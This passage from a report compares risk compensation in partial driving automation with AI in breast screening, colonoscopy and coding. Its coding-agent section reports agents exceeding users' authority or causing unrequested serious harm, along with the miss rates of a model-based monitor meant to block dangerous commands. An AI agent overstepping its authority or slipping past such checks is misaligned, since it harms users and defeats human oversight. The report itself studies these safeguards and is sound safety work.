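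Hoy and colleagues used Taiwanese insurance records from 2011 and 2012, with almost 2.4 million observations, to study people who changed cars between the two years. Some moved to a car with better brakes or more airbags, and others to a car with worse brakes or fewer airbags. Comparing each driver's record before and after the change removes the effect of lasting differences between cautious and reckless people. The same method could work for drivers who gain or lose lane centering, and it would need only records that insurers already have. But people often change cars because something else in their lives has changed. Someone who buys a car with lane centering because of a new, longer commute would drive more even if the feature had no effect.

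## Can design keep a convenience feature from raising risk?

Design can probably remove much of the added risk. Limits on what the system will do look more dependable than reminders to pay attention, because drivers quickly learn how little they must do to silence a reminder. The evidence comes from studies of behavior and investigations of individual crashes, not crash rates, so it shows how safeguards fail more clearly than how much harm they prevent.

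### How drivers learned Autopilot's reminders

Autopilot in a 2020 Tesla Model 3 checked the driver's attention only through a steering-wheel sensor that measured the turning force from the driver's hands. If the sensor detected no force for a short time, the display showed an icon, a flashing blue light and a written message. The driver could clear the reminder by nudging the wheel, tapping the turn-signal stalk or moving a dial. Otherwise the car gave increasingly insistent alerts, then slowed to a stop and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

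IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes a study, conducted with MIT, of 14 people who had never used partial automation. In a month, they drove just over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles. They usually responded within about three seconds, and only 72 warnings, just under 2 percent, escalated beyond the first reminder.

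From the first week to the fourth, the rate of first reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26 percent, while the rate of escalations fell by 64 percent. An average reminder was about 71 percent less likely to escalate (0.36 ÷ 1.26 ≈ 0.29). The reminders succeeded at getting a quick response, but as the weeks passed, drivers looked away, did other things and took both hands off the wheel more often during the alerts and in the ten seconds before and after them. They also took their hands off again sooner after an alert stopped.

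Some of this learning may have been harmless. About half of the warnings came when the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but wasn't turning it enough for the sensor to detect. A driver who was watching the road would also learn to clear such a warning quickly. The extra distraction around the alerts is harder to explain as harmless, though with 14 drivers, a few people could account for much of it.

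### Locking drivers out

Autopilot locked drivers out 16 times during the study, and 12 of those lockouts involved the same person. Losing the system for the rest of a trip evidently did not deter that driver.

Tesla has since added a longer penalty. According to *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a section of Tesla's owner's manual, each lockout counts as a "strikeout", and five strikeouts suspend automated steering for a week. Tesla forgives a strikeout if the driver goes three and a half days without another. A driver with 12 evenly spaced lockouts in a month would reach five about ten days after the first. But a driver with one every four days would never be suspended, because each strikeout would expire before the next.

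A suspended driver keeps the car's emergency features, which is sensible, but also keeps adaptive cruise control (ACC). In the Boston study, ACC without lane centering accounted for nearly all of the extra speeding, so suspension does little to reduce speeding.

### Cameras and the two BlueCruise crashes

A camera that tracks the driver's eyes measures attention more directly than a sensor in the steering wheel. Ford uses one in BlueCruise, a partial automation system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on approved highways. In early 2024, two Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise hands-free hit stationary vehicles at night, killing three people. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its final findings in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026).

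In San Antonio, the Ford was going 74.7 mph on an interstate with a 70 mph limit when it hit a Honda that had stopped in the center lane. Another driver had just swerved around the Honda. The Ford's camera system recorded that in the last five seconds its driver looked at the central screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, and glanced at the road after each look, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. Those glances were too short for him to recognize the danger, but each one restarted the countdown to the next alert.

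In Philadelphia, the driver was impaired by alcohol, and cannabis may have worsened the impairment. She was going about 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone. The system recorded her as looking through the windshield for the last five seconds before the crash. An image from two seconds before the crash showed her holding a rectangular object, probably a phone, near the top of the steering wheel. Investigators put another driver in the same position in the same model of car and had him look at a phone there. The system classified him as looking at the windshield every time.

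Euro NCAP, the European program that rates new cars for safety, requires stricter monitoring for its top ratings. The table compares its requirements, as the NTSB describes them, with the two Fords.

| | Fords in the crashes | Euro NCAP's requirement |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Alert after 5 seconds | Alert after 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | No alert | Alert after a total of 10 seconds within 30 |
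| Look at the road that restarts the count | 0.4 seconds or less was enough | 2 seconds |
| Phone held at the top of the wheel | Not detected | Must be detected |

At 74.7 mph, the two-second difference in the first row is about 219 feet of travel. The NTSB estimates that the San Antonio driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, well above the ten-second threshold. A stricter system still might not have warned him in time, because he may have restarted the count by looking at the road for two full seconds. He received alerts 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, and the Philadelphia driver received one 26 seconds before hers. The alerts brought both drivers' eyes back toward the road, but not for long enough or with enough attention to prevent the crashes.

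### Limits on place, and emergency braking that stays on

A system can be restricted to suitable roads whether or not the driver is paying attention. Ford uses maps to confine hands-free BlueCruise to approved highways, and the NTSB praised this. But both crashes happened on approved highways, and the system did not adjust for the Philadelphia work zone, which had narrower lanes and a lower speed limit. BlueCruise also has a mode that works on most roads with adequate lane markings but requires hands on the wheel.

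A carmaker can also prevent drivers from turning off automatic emergency braking (AEB) while automation is on. Ford lets them turn it off, although it comes back on the next time the car starts. The case for locking AEB on is strong, because it prevents many rear-end crashes and partial automation gives drivers more opportunity to stop paying attention.

However, it would not have prevented these two crashes, because neither driver had switched AEB off. The system failed to brake because it probably could not handle a stationary vehicle approached at highway speed in the dark. The NTSB found that AEB and the collision warning would have been more likely to help in Philadelphia if the car had been going 45 mph. Limiting speed can therefore make a protective feature more effective and a crash less severe.

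### Three kinds of intelligent speed assistance

Intelligent speed assistance (ISA) finds the speed limit from a digital map, from a camera that reads signs, or from both. It then responds in one of three ways:

- Advisory ISA shows a warning or sounds an alert above the limit, and the driver decides whether to slow down.
- Resisting ISA makes the accelerator pedal push back, but the driver can press harder and continue.
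- Limiting ISA restricts power so that the car doesn't accelerate past the limit, often with a way to override it.

When ACC is on, a resisting pedal has no effect because the driver's foot isn't on it. An advisory alert still works, but drivers may learn little from it, since many deliberately chose a speed over the limit. The most direct approach is to tie ACC's set speed to the limit.

Ford already sells such a system, Intelligent Adaptive Cruise Control, which adjusts the cruising speed when the limit changes. But drivers can use BlueCruise without it, and they can set it to allow up to 20 mph over the limit.

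The Boston figures give a rough idea of how much this tolerance matters. They imply an average speed of about 71.65 mph with ACC on a 65 mph road. The table applies the power model again, with an exponent of 4, and assumes that drivers keep ACC on and otherwise behave the same.

| Highest speed that ACC allows | Average speed | Fatal crashes, compared with no cap |
|---|---|---|
| The limit | 65 mph | About 32% fewer |
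| 5 mph over | 69.75 mph or less | At least 10% fewer |
| 20 mph over | About 71.65 mph | Almost no change |

In the second row, the average speed could be at most 65 + 0.95 × 5 = 69.75 mph, because drivers with ACC sped 95 percent of the time and some would have stayed less than 5 mph over the limit anyway. That is almost the same as the 69.7 mph that people averaged when driving by hand, so a cap 5 mph above the limit would remove roughly the extra speed associated with ACC. A cap 20 mph above the limit would affect only extreme speeders. The percentages are uncertain because the power model is unreliable at these speeds.

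Withdrawing help gradually is a gentler option than imposing a cap. Melman and colleagues report that, in the Delft simulator, steering assistance that faded at high speed encouraged drivers to stay near the limit.

### When the system picks a speed over the limit

Tesla has moved in the opposite direction with its Full Self-Driving (FSD) system, which once let drivers choose a maximum speed with a scroll wheel. According to the release notes in Tessie's *Version 2025.32.8.20*, the wheel now selects a speed profile instead, and "the more assertive the profile, the higher the max speed."

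Tesla's manual describes five profiles. Sloth, the default, stays under the speed limit. Chill keeps to slower lanes, and Standard matches the flow of traffic. Hurry goes faster and changes lanes more often, and Mad Max is faster still. The car keeps the driver's last choice for the next trip. *Tesla’s FSD no longer lets drivers set their own speed*, published by Larry's World, describes a technology journalist's test of the new version in which only Sloth stayed within the limit.

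This differs from speeding with ACC, where a driver who sets 72 mph in a 65 zone has chosen that speed. With FSD, the driver chooses a style and the software works out the speed, yet Tesla still holds the driver responsible for it. In August 2026, Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, called a driver-set maximum "an anti pattern", a software term for a bad solution, and said the company was working on inferring users' preferences from their behavior. Teslarati, which reported the remark, also quoted owners who said they often had to take over because the speed was wrong.

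Tesla's best argument is that a car should fit in with surrounding traffic. In Europe, Tesla asked regulators to let FSD exceed the detected limit when traffic conditions make a higher speed appropriate. A car much slower than those around it may cause more overtaking. But by Elvik and colleagues' estimates, a faster driver still runs a higher risk, so keeping up with speeding traffic still adds risk. The Dutch-market edition of Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* describes a more transparent control, in which the driver sets the maximum speed as a fixed percentage above the detected limit. Drivers in the Netherlands must also watch a tutorial and pass a quiz before using the system.

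US regulators have asked about the profiles, but their main investigation of FSD concerns violations other than speeding. Claims Journal's *Agency Questions Tesla About ‘Mad Max’ Driver Assistance Mode* (2025) reported that NHTSA had contacted Tesla for more information about Mad Max. Earlier that month, the agency had opened an investigation into 2.9 million Teslas with FSD, citing 58 reports of traffic violations that included 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In December, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) defined the alleged defect as running red lights, driving the wrong way, using the wrong lane and committing violations at railroad crossings.

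A separate federal inquiry concerns the speed of Tesla's driverless Robotaxis. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) describes a petition alleging that these cars speed in school zones, with three video links as support. The agency opened a review in October 2026 to decide whether to investigate, and it had no reports of crashes. Because no driver chooses a Robotaxi's speed, any speeding would be due to design alone.

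### Temporary limits in work zones

Work zones are the hardest case for any cap on speed, because the limit can change overnight and the map may be out of date. *Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles* (Martinez-Sanchez, Maquiling and colleagues, 2026) cites 899 deaths in American work zones in 2023 and says that speeding contributes to roughly a third of fatal work-zone incidents each year. A worker hit at 40 mph has about a 20 percent chance of surviving, compared with about 90 percent at 20 mph.

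The Philadelphia Ford's map listed the usual limit of 55 mph. Its camera should have been able to read the clearly visible 45 mph signs, and Ford's system uses the camera's reading when it differs from the map's. The NTSB inferred that Intelligent Adaptive Cruise Control was off, because even its most permissive setting would have held the car to 65 mph.

That setting would not have helped much. A crash's energy rises with the square of speed, so hitting the stopped car at 65 mph instead of 72.4 would have involved about 19 percent less energy. At 45 mph, the crash would have involved 61 percent less, even without braking.

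Other work zones have signs that are harder to read, such as electronic boards that alternate between messages and whose lights can flicker on camera, hiding parts of the text. Martinez-Sanchez and colleagues built a prototype that detects work zones and reads temporary limits using an ordinary camera and an inexpensive computer. In 35 minutes of driving, 95 percent of the limits it reported were correct, but it found only 54 percent of the limits posted. These percentages and the single false report imply that it found 21 of 39 limits, so the test was small.

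If a work zone had three signs and the prototype had an independent 54 percent chance of reading each one, it would miss all three about 10 percent of the time. The real figure could be much higher, because glare or an unusual type of sign could cause the prototype to miss every sign in a zone.

The prototype was better at recognizing that it was in a work zone. In a separate test on 490 video sequences, it detected 96.5 percent of work zones, though almost a third of its detections were wrong. With so many false alarms, it would be safer for a car to lower its maximum speed gradually, or to require hands on the wheel until the driver confirms the limit, than to brake sharply. The NTSB similarly suggested that BlueCruise could allow less speeding in work zones.

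### What the NTSB recommended

The NTSB determined that distraction and overreliance on BlueCruise were part of the probable cause of both crashes. In Philadelphia, it also blamed the driver's impairment and listed two contributing factors: her speed and Ford's failure to integrate speed control properly with BlueCruise. It recommended that Ford:

- warn drivers about repeated short glances away from the road, and distinguish a look at the road from a look at a phone;
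- keep AEB on whenever BlueCruise is in use;
- set speed tolerances that suit the traffic, the road and the system's capabilities.

The NTSB asked NHTSA to require similar driver monitoring in all new cars with partial automation, and asked the Department of Transportation for design guidelines that include maximum speeds. It also wants these cars to record more data. The San Antonio car's main BlueCruise module failed to record the crash, and the Philadelphia car's was designed to save only the last two seconds of data before impact. Without Ford's help, investigators could not have established that BlueCruise was on in either car.

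The NTSB can't enforce its recommendations. ArcaMax reported that NHTSA, which has enforcement powers, was still investigating the crashes separately. Ford replied that drivers are always responsible for adjusting their speed and can't use BlueCruise above 80 mph. The NTSB gives a maximum of 113 mph for the hands-on mode, so Ford's figure may apply only to hands-free driving.

### How the ratings score these designs

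IIHS began rating the safeguards in partial automation in March 2024, nine days after the Philadelphia crash. According to IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024), only one of the first 14 systems was acceptable, two were marginal and 11 were poor. PropertyCasualty360's *Most partially automated vehicles lack proper safeguards, IIHS reports* (2024) lists them by name:

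| Rating | Systems |
|---|---|
| Good | None |
| Acceptable | Lexus Teammate |
| Marginal | GM Super Cruise, Nissan ProPILOT Assist with Navi-Link |
| Poor | 11 systems, including Ford BlueCruise, Tesla Autopilot and Tesla Full Self-Driving (Beta) |

To earn a good rating from IIHS, a system must monitor both the driver's gaze and hands and use several types of escalating alert. IIHS also checks whether a weight on the steering wheel can fool the system. The ratings penalize systems that work with automatic emergency braking off or seat belts unbuckled, according to Autobody News. The results describe an earlier generation of software, and the Tesla versions tested, for example, predated a December 2023 recall.

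Unlike IIHS, Euro NCAP tests how well ACC itself performs. Its assisted-driving assessment covers both the car's behavior and driver monitoring, and includes approaches to a stationary vehicle at up to 130 km/h (81 mph). Both BlueCruise crashes happened below that speed, though at night. The European approach is more complete, because a system could do well in the IIHS ratings by monitoring the driver closely and still fail to stop for a parked car. Neither set of ratings directly measures whether drivers pay more attention on ordinary trips.

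### Do strict safeguards make people give up or cheat?

Strict monitoring may annoy some people so much that they stop using the system. How much this matters depends on how much safety they lose by stopping. Suppose a system cuts crash risk by 10 percent when the driver is watching and raises it by 20 percent when the driver is not. If drivers are inattentive 30 percent of the time, the average risk is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 1.2, or 99 percent of the risk of driving by hand. If strict monitoring reduces inattention to 10 percent of the time, the risk falls to 93 percent. About 86 percent of users would have to go back to driving by hand before the average risk returned to 99 percent.

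The objection is stronger for a better system. If the system cut risk by 40 percent when the driver was watching, the gain would disappear once about 35 percent of users stopped using the system. It would take fewer if the most attentive drivers quit first. That could easily happen with steering-wheel sensors, since half of Autopilot's reminders went to people who already had a hand on the wheel.

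The Volvo trial described earlier gives little evidence that stricter warnings reduce use. The drivers who received more urgent warnings to hold the wheel used Pilot Assist far more than the other groups, but IIHS had recruited frequent highway drivers for that group. Use fell in all three groups during the month, so the warnings can't explain the whole decline. A carmaker could test this idea by giving stricter alerts to a random half of its cars and comparing hours of use and time spent looking away from the road.

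There is better evidence that people get around safeguards, often without any special device. Before a fatal crash in Williston, Florida, that the NTSB investigated in 2017, a Tesla driver used Autopilot for 37 minutes, and the car detected force on the wheel for only 25 seconds of that time. Tesla now threatens to ban people who use devices to fool its monitoring, but this doesn't address drivers who satisfy the monitoring with brief nudges or glances.

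The NTSB favors designs that keep people involved in driving over designs that only monitor them. Some lane centering systems share the steering with the driver and hold the car less precisely in the middle of the lane. Research cited by the NTSB found that this keeps drivers more engaged, apparently because they can feel that the steering is imperfect. It works only if they keep their hands on the wheel, which rules out hands-free driving.

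Annoyance is a more serious problem for protective features. A driver who turns off automatic emergency braking because of false alarms loses substantial protection, whereas giving up lane centering because of constant reminders mainly means losing a convenience. Carmakers can therefore risk annoying drivers much more when enforcing proper use of convenience features than when deciding how often protective ones interrupt.

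## Does the same division appear in AI products outside the car?

The same division appears in medicine and software, but there a single product is often both protective and convenient. An AI system for breast screening can save radiologists work and help them find cancer. Medicine has better evidence on harm, including one large randomized trial. In software, researchers have mostly measured what people approve and how secure their code is, rather than the resulting damage.

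| Product | What it protects against | Routine work it removes | Kind of feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI support for reading mammograms | Missed breast cancer | Much of the reading | Both |
| AI polyp detection in colonoscopy | Missed growths that could become cancer | None | Protective |
| Security scanner | Known weaknesses in code | Little | Protective |
| Coding assistant | Nothing in particular | Writing code | Convenience |
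| Coding agent | Nothing in particular | Writing code and running commands | Convenience |
| Permission prompt | Harmful actions by an agent | None (it adds work) | Protective |
| Automated check on an agent's actions | Harmful actions by an agent | Approving each action | Both |

### Breast screening

In standard Swedish screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard reading or reading with AI support. The AI determined whether one or two radiologists would read each examination and helped them detect cancer. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, a single radiologist read about 90 percent of the AI-supported examinations. This reduced the average from 2 readings per examination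 to about 1.1, which explains almost all of the 44 percent cut in reading work.

The main outcome was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The rate was 12 percent lower with AI, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher. The researchers had set out to show that AI was no more than 20 percent worse than standard reading, and the upper end of the interval was just within that limit.

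Screening with AI found 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent without it. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5 percent in both groups. The detection figure is harder to interpret than it looks. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, gives detection rates of 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000 women. With the group sizes in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, we can estimate the number of cancers:

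| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | About 340 | About 264 |
| Interval cancers | About 82 | About 93 |

Screening with AI found about 76 more cancers but reduced interval cancers by only about 11. Because the researchers assigned women at random, the two groups probably started with similar numbers of cancers, so most of the extra ones would not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Finding some of them early may have saved lives, but others might never have caused harm, and finding those would have led only to unnecessary treatment. Detecting a harmless cancer still counts as a success in the 80.5 percent. As Sánchez points out, the trial did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis.

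The trial also avoids a problem in most studies of cars. Its result already includes any change in how carefully radiologists read, and the AI can't lead women to attend more screenings because the program decides when to invite them.

It doesn't show what the radiologists did differently, but smaller experiments suggest that they rely on the AI even when it is wrong. In one that Sánchez describes, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82 to 46 percent among very experienced readers and from 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced ones. In another, ten British readers found a median of 71 percent of a set of cancers without AI, but only 39 percent with an AI that missed those cancers.

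AI can still provide a net benefit despite such reliance. Suppose that readers find 71 percent of all cancers unaided, and that with AI they find 90 percent of the cancers it flags and 39 percent of those it misses. If the AI flags 85 of every 100 cancers, readers find 0.85 × 90 + 0.15 × 39, or about 82. The benefit disappears only if the AI flags fewer than about 63. The 71 and 39 percent figures come from a test set with an unusually large number of AI errors, and the other figures are hypothetical.

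### Colonoscopy and unaided skill

In a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the colon that can become cancer. AI detection software marks possible growths on the screen, but the doctor still has to steer the camera, inspect the colon and decide what to remove. This makes the software a protective feature, much like blind spot detection in a car.

A meta-analysis of 28 randomized trials, cited in *Colorectal Cancer*, found that AI raised the share of colonoscopies that found at least one adenoma by 20 percent. However, according to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, many of the additional adenomas are tiny, and no randomized trial has shown that the software prevents cancers or deaths. Doctors using it also remove 11 to 39 percent more polyps that could not have become cancer.

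Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, examined how doctors perform when the AI is off. They studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers for about three months before and three months after the centers introduced AI. In the second period, the AI switched on automatically on some dates and off on others.

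| | Colonoscopies | Share with at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After its introduction, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After its introduction, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Detection with the AI on was no higher than before. The overall detection rate in the second period was 24 percent.

If the AI caused this drop, it also creates a problem for randomized trials. Someone who looked only at the second period would conclude that AI raised detection from 22.4 to 25.3 percent, even though doctors had done better before they had it. The trial suggested earlier for adaptive cruise control (ACC), in which researchers disable the system on randomly chosen days, could have the same problem. Drivers used to ACC might drive worse on those days, which would make ACC look safer than it is.

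But AI may not have caused the drop. Colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suggested that the heavier workload could have tired doctors or left them less time. Budzyń and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to the suspension of Poland's screening program, which allowed the centers to take more patients from waiting lists. Those patients may have differed from earlier ones. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the colon. The centers with the highest detection rates at the start had the largest declines, which could partly be because those rates were high by chance and then returned to normal.

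Osmani also doubted that doctors averaging more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months. They may simply have changed their habits. A Norwegian trial supports this explanation. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. Less experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 31.9 percent of colonoscopies before AI, 39.5 percent with it and 36.3 percent afterward. For experienced doctors, the figures were 28.3, 26.7 and 27.2 percent. After adjustment, neither group performed significantly differently before and after using AI.

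The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors still used AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so reliance may fade once doctors stop using AI. But the less experienced Norwegian doctors were about 17 months further into the study by the last phase, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill.

A change in doctors' habits isn't necessarily harmful. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that doctors might pay less attention to spotting growths and more to exposing the whole colon or deciding what to remove. This shift becomes unsafe if the AI fails and nobody has kept the skill of spotting growths unaided, so they recommended regular practice with the AI switched off. In the Polish study, the number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed, so there was no sign that doctors missed more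 of the most dangerous growths, although these were rare.

### Code that works but isn't secure

A security scanner searches code for known kinds of weakness and warns the developer, much as a collision warning alerts a driver. Because it only checks existing code, it gives developers little direct reason to produce more. A coding assistant writes code, so it can change both how much code developers produce and how carefully they think about it.

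*Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that about 40 percent of suggestions from an early version of GitHub Copilot had security flaws. Perry and colleagues found that 47 people using Codex, then an OpenAI model for writing code, wrote less secure code and were more likely to overestimate its security. But when Sandoval and colleagues tested 58 students with the same model, serious security bugs increased by at most 10 percent. These results are now mainly of historical interest because the models are several generations old.

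Mousavi and colleagues ran a newer experiment with 44 professional developers. Each wrote two short Java programs, one with Copilot and one without, and the researchers randomized which was which. One program had to connect securely to a server, and the other had to read a user's Gmail inbox with permission. Copilot made the programs more likely to work but did not make them significantly more secure. The researchers had told all the developers that they would judge the code's security, yet only two mentioned security in their requests to Copilot. Many wrongly believed that their code was secure.

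This combination could increase harm even if each program is no less secure than before. A company is unlikely to release a program that doesn't work, but it may release one that works but is insecure. However, Copilot ran on GPT-4o in this experiment, and current models are much more capable.

Developers who use AI assistants may also be thinking about security later in their work. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), a study of 15 software engineers, found that with these assistants they thought about security less while writing code and more while reviewing it. A scanner might catch what they miss in review, or it might give them a reason to review less carefully.

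### Who checks what an agent does?

A coding agent can also run commands, change files and contact outside services. It might delete a database or publish a password, and the finished code may show no sign of either mistake. Many agents therefore ask permission before certain actions. Like a lane departure warning, a permission prompt protects people only if they heed it.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use these agents. Sixty-four percent said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share was 61 percent even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Developers who gave agents more freedom did not use more safeguards to compensate, and they tended to approve more actions without close review.

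Developers who knew about the danger were not more careful either. Among those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70 percent often approved something without close review, compared with 43 percent of the others. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which they needed to consider because heavy users may hear about more incidents. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, so the exact percentages may not apply to developers in general.

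Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97 percent of permission prompts. This doesn't prove that users aren't reading the prompts, because a perfectly careful user would also approve 97 percent if that many were harmless.

The company got better evidence from an experiment in which it hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer at work. But *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an independent experiment in which 113 people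 supervised a simulated day of agent actions and explicitly approved most of the actions that exceeded the agent's authority.

Anthropic's alternative is auto mode, in which a second AI model checks the agent's actions and blocks the dangerous ones. It blocked 89 percent of the commands in the experiment. Auto mode also spares the developer most of the prompts, so it is both a protective feature and a convenience.

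A protective feature is less reliable when the danger is harder to recognize. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of auto mode missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. It also blocked 0.4 percent of harmless actions. Anthropic warned that auto mode should not replace careful human review of high-stakes systems.

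Auto mode also lets agents do more, and enough extra activity would cancel its benefit. The testers let through 910 dangerous commands and auto mode let through 116. If developers are as inattentive as the testers, agents in auto mode would have to attempt almost eight times as many dangerous commands for the same number to get through. With the 17 percent miss rate, the figure is about five times. But for a careful developer who catches 90 percent of dangerous commands, auto mode with that miss rate would be worse even if agents attempted no more of them.

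Among business customers, people who use auto mode submit about 25 percent more pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase). That is far below an eightfold increase, but a pull request can involve any number of commands. Productive developers may also be more likely to choose auto mode.

Anthropic also looked for actual harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and an AI model rated the severity. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 percent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. These figures cover only flagged sessions, so the overall rates would be equal if the systems flagged auto mode sessions 2.6 times as often as manual approval sessions. Developers also choose the mode, just as drivers choose when to turn on Autopilot.

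Users bypass permission checks from the start in a quarter of interactive sessions, much as some drivers switch off lane keeping assistance because it annoys them. For these users, auto mode adds protection. Some people who give agents more freedom also supervise them differently. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often.

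### Where the comparison with driving fails

Software has no agreed unit of exposure comparable to miles driven or the number of women screened. Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, according to Anthropic, but an hour could involve one command or hundreds.

The choice of unit can reverse the result. Suppose a developer makes 100 changes a month by hand, and 2 introduce a security flaw. With an agent, the developer makes 200 changes a month, and 3 introduce a flaw. Flaws per change fall by 25 percent, but flaws per developer rise by 50 percent. Counting changes is also less reliable than counting miles, because an agent's change may be much larger than a person's.

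Harm in software and medicine can also take a long time to appear. A car crash has a known time and place, so investigators can check which features were on. A thief might use a leaked password months later, when nobody remembers the command that exposed it. A missed adenoma may take years to become cancer. Researchers therefore count insecure programs, approved commands or missed adenomas, and have to assume these lead to harm.

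Outside the car, the person who takes the risk is often not the one who gets hurt. Drivers endanger themselves as well as others, which gives them a reason to be careful, but a radiologist's mistake harms a patient, and a developer's may harm thousands of customers. Theories in which people balance convenience against their own safety may therefore predict more caution than these users show. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65 developers worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. For six of the seven types of action, they reported approving the action without close review more often than other developers did.

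AI software also changes faster than most cars do. Anthropic released a preview of auto mode on March 24, 2026, and made it available to all Claude Code users on July 10, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). It became the default for many users in August. During tests by the safety company Apollo Research, Anthropic improved the check, and the share of simulated attacks it missed fell from 12 to 7 percent. The Swedish trial took almost five years from first enrollment to publication of its results on interval cancers. A trial that long would test many versions of a coding agent, while one lasting a few weeks could test a single version but would miss most of the harm that takes months to appear.

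## How should an AI product be classified when it both protects and invites risk?

Regulators should classify each function of such a product separately, taking into account how people behave when they use it. Most existing rules classify products by what the maker intends or by how the technology works. Regulators can check either before a product goes on sale, but neither shows whether users will respond by taking more risk.

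### Three bases for classification

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) and lane centering show how the main approaches differ.

| Basis | Who uses it | AEB | Lane centering | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose | EU AI Act, US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Safety | Convenience, unless its failure would be dangerous | Harm from a feature that works as intended |
| Technical level | SAE International | Level 0 or no level | Level 1, or Level 2 with adaptive cruise control (ACC) | Whether the driver is actually watching |
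| Demonstrated effect | IIHS | Safety | Convenience until good evidence shows a safety benefit | Anything too new to have crash data |

The EU's AI Act places strict duties on "high-risk" AI. AI in a regulated product is high-risk if it is a safety component and the law requires an outside assessment of the product. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), which amends the Act, narrowed the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of assistance, automation or convenience does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

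Automatic emergency braking (AEB) qualifies because of its purpose. Lane centering would probably qualify too, because a malfunction could steer the car into a barrier. But a voice assistant that helps a driver write emails would probably not qualify, even though it could distract the driver and contribute to a crash while working perfectly.

Behavioral adaptation often occurs without a malfunction. The Boston drivers sped more with ACC that held exactly the speed they had chosen. The AI Act requires providers to consider foreseeable misuse and over-reliance only if their AI qualifies as high-risk. For AI in regulated products, these duties apply from August 2, 2028, according to the European Parliament. They will cover medical devices directly, while the EU plans to add corresponding requirements for cars to its vehicle laws.

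The FDA also starts from intended use, which it judges from a product's labels, advertising and other evidence of what the seller means it to do. It has separate categories for radiology software that moves urgent cases up the list and software that marks possible cancers, although one image-recognition model could do both. The separation helps the FDA ask for evidence suited to each use. But a hospital might buy software to help its radiologists and then give them less time for each image, which would change the risk without changing the label.

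SAE International's levels depend on how a feature and its driver are supposed to share the driving. China's new national standard for partial automation similarly defines these systems as ones that help with steering and speed while the driver continuously watches the traffic, according to Beijing News' article on its release, *《智能网联汽车 组合驾驶辅助系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026). A system still fits both definitions when its driver is distracted, as some drivers often were in the Volvo trial.

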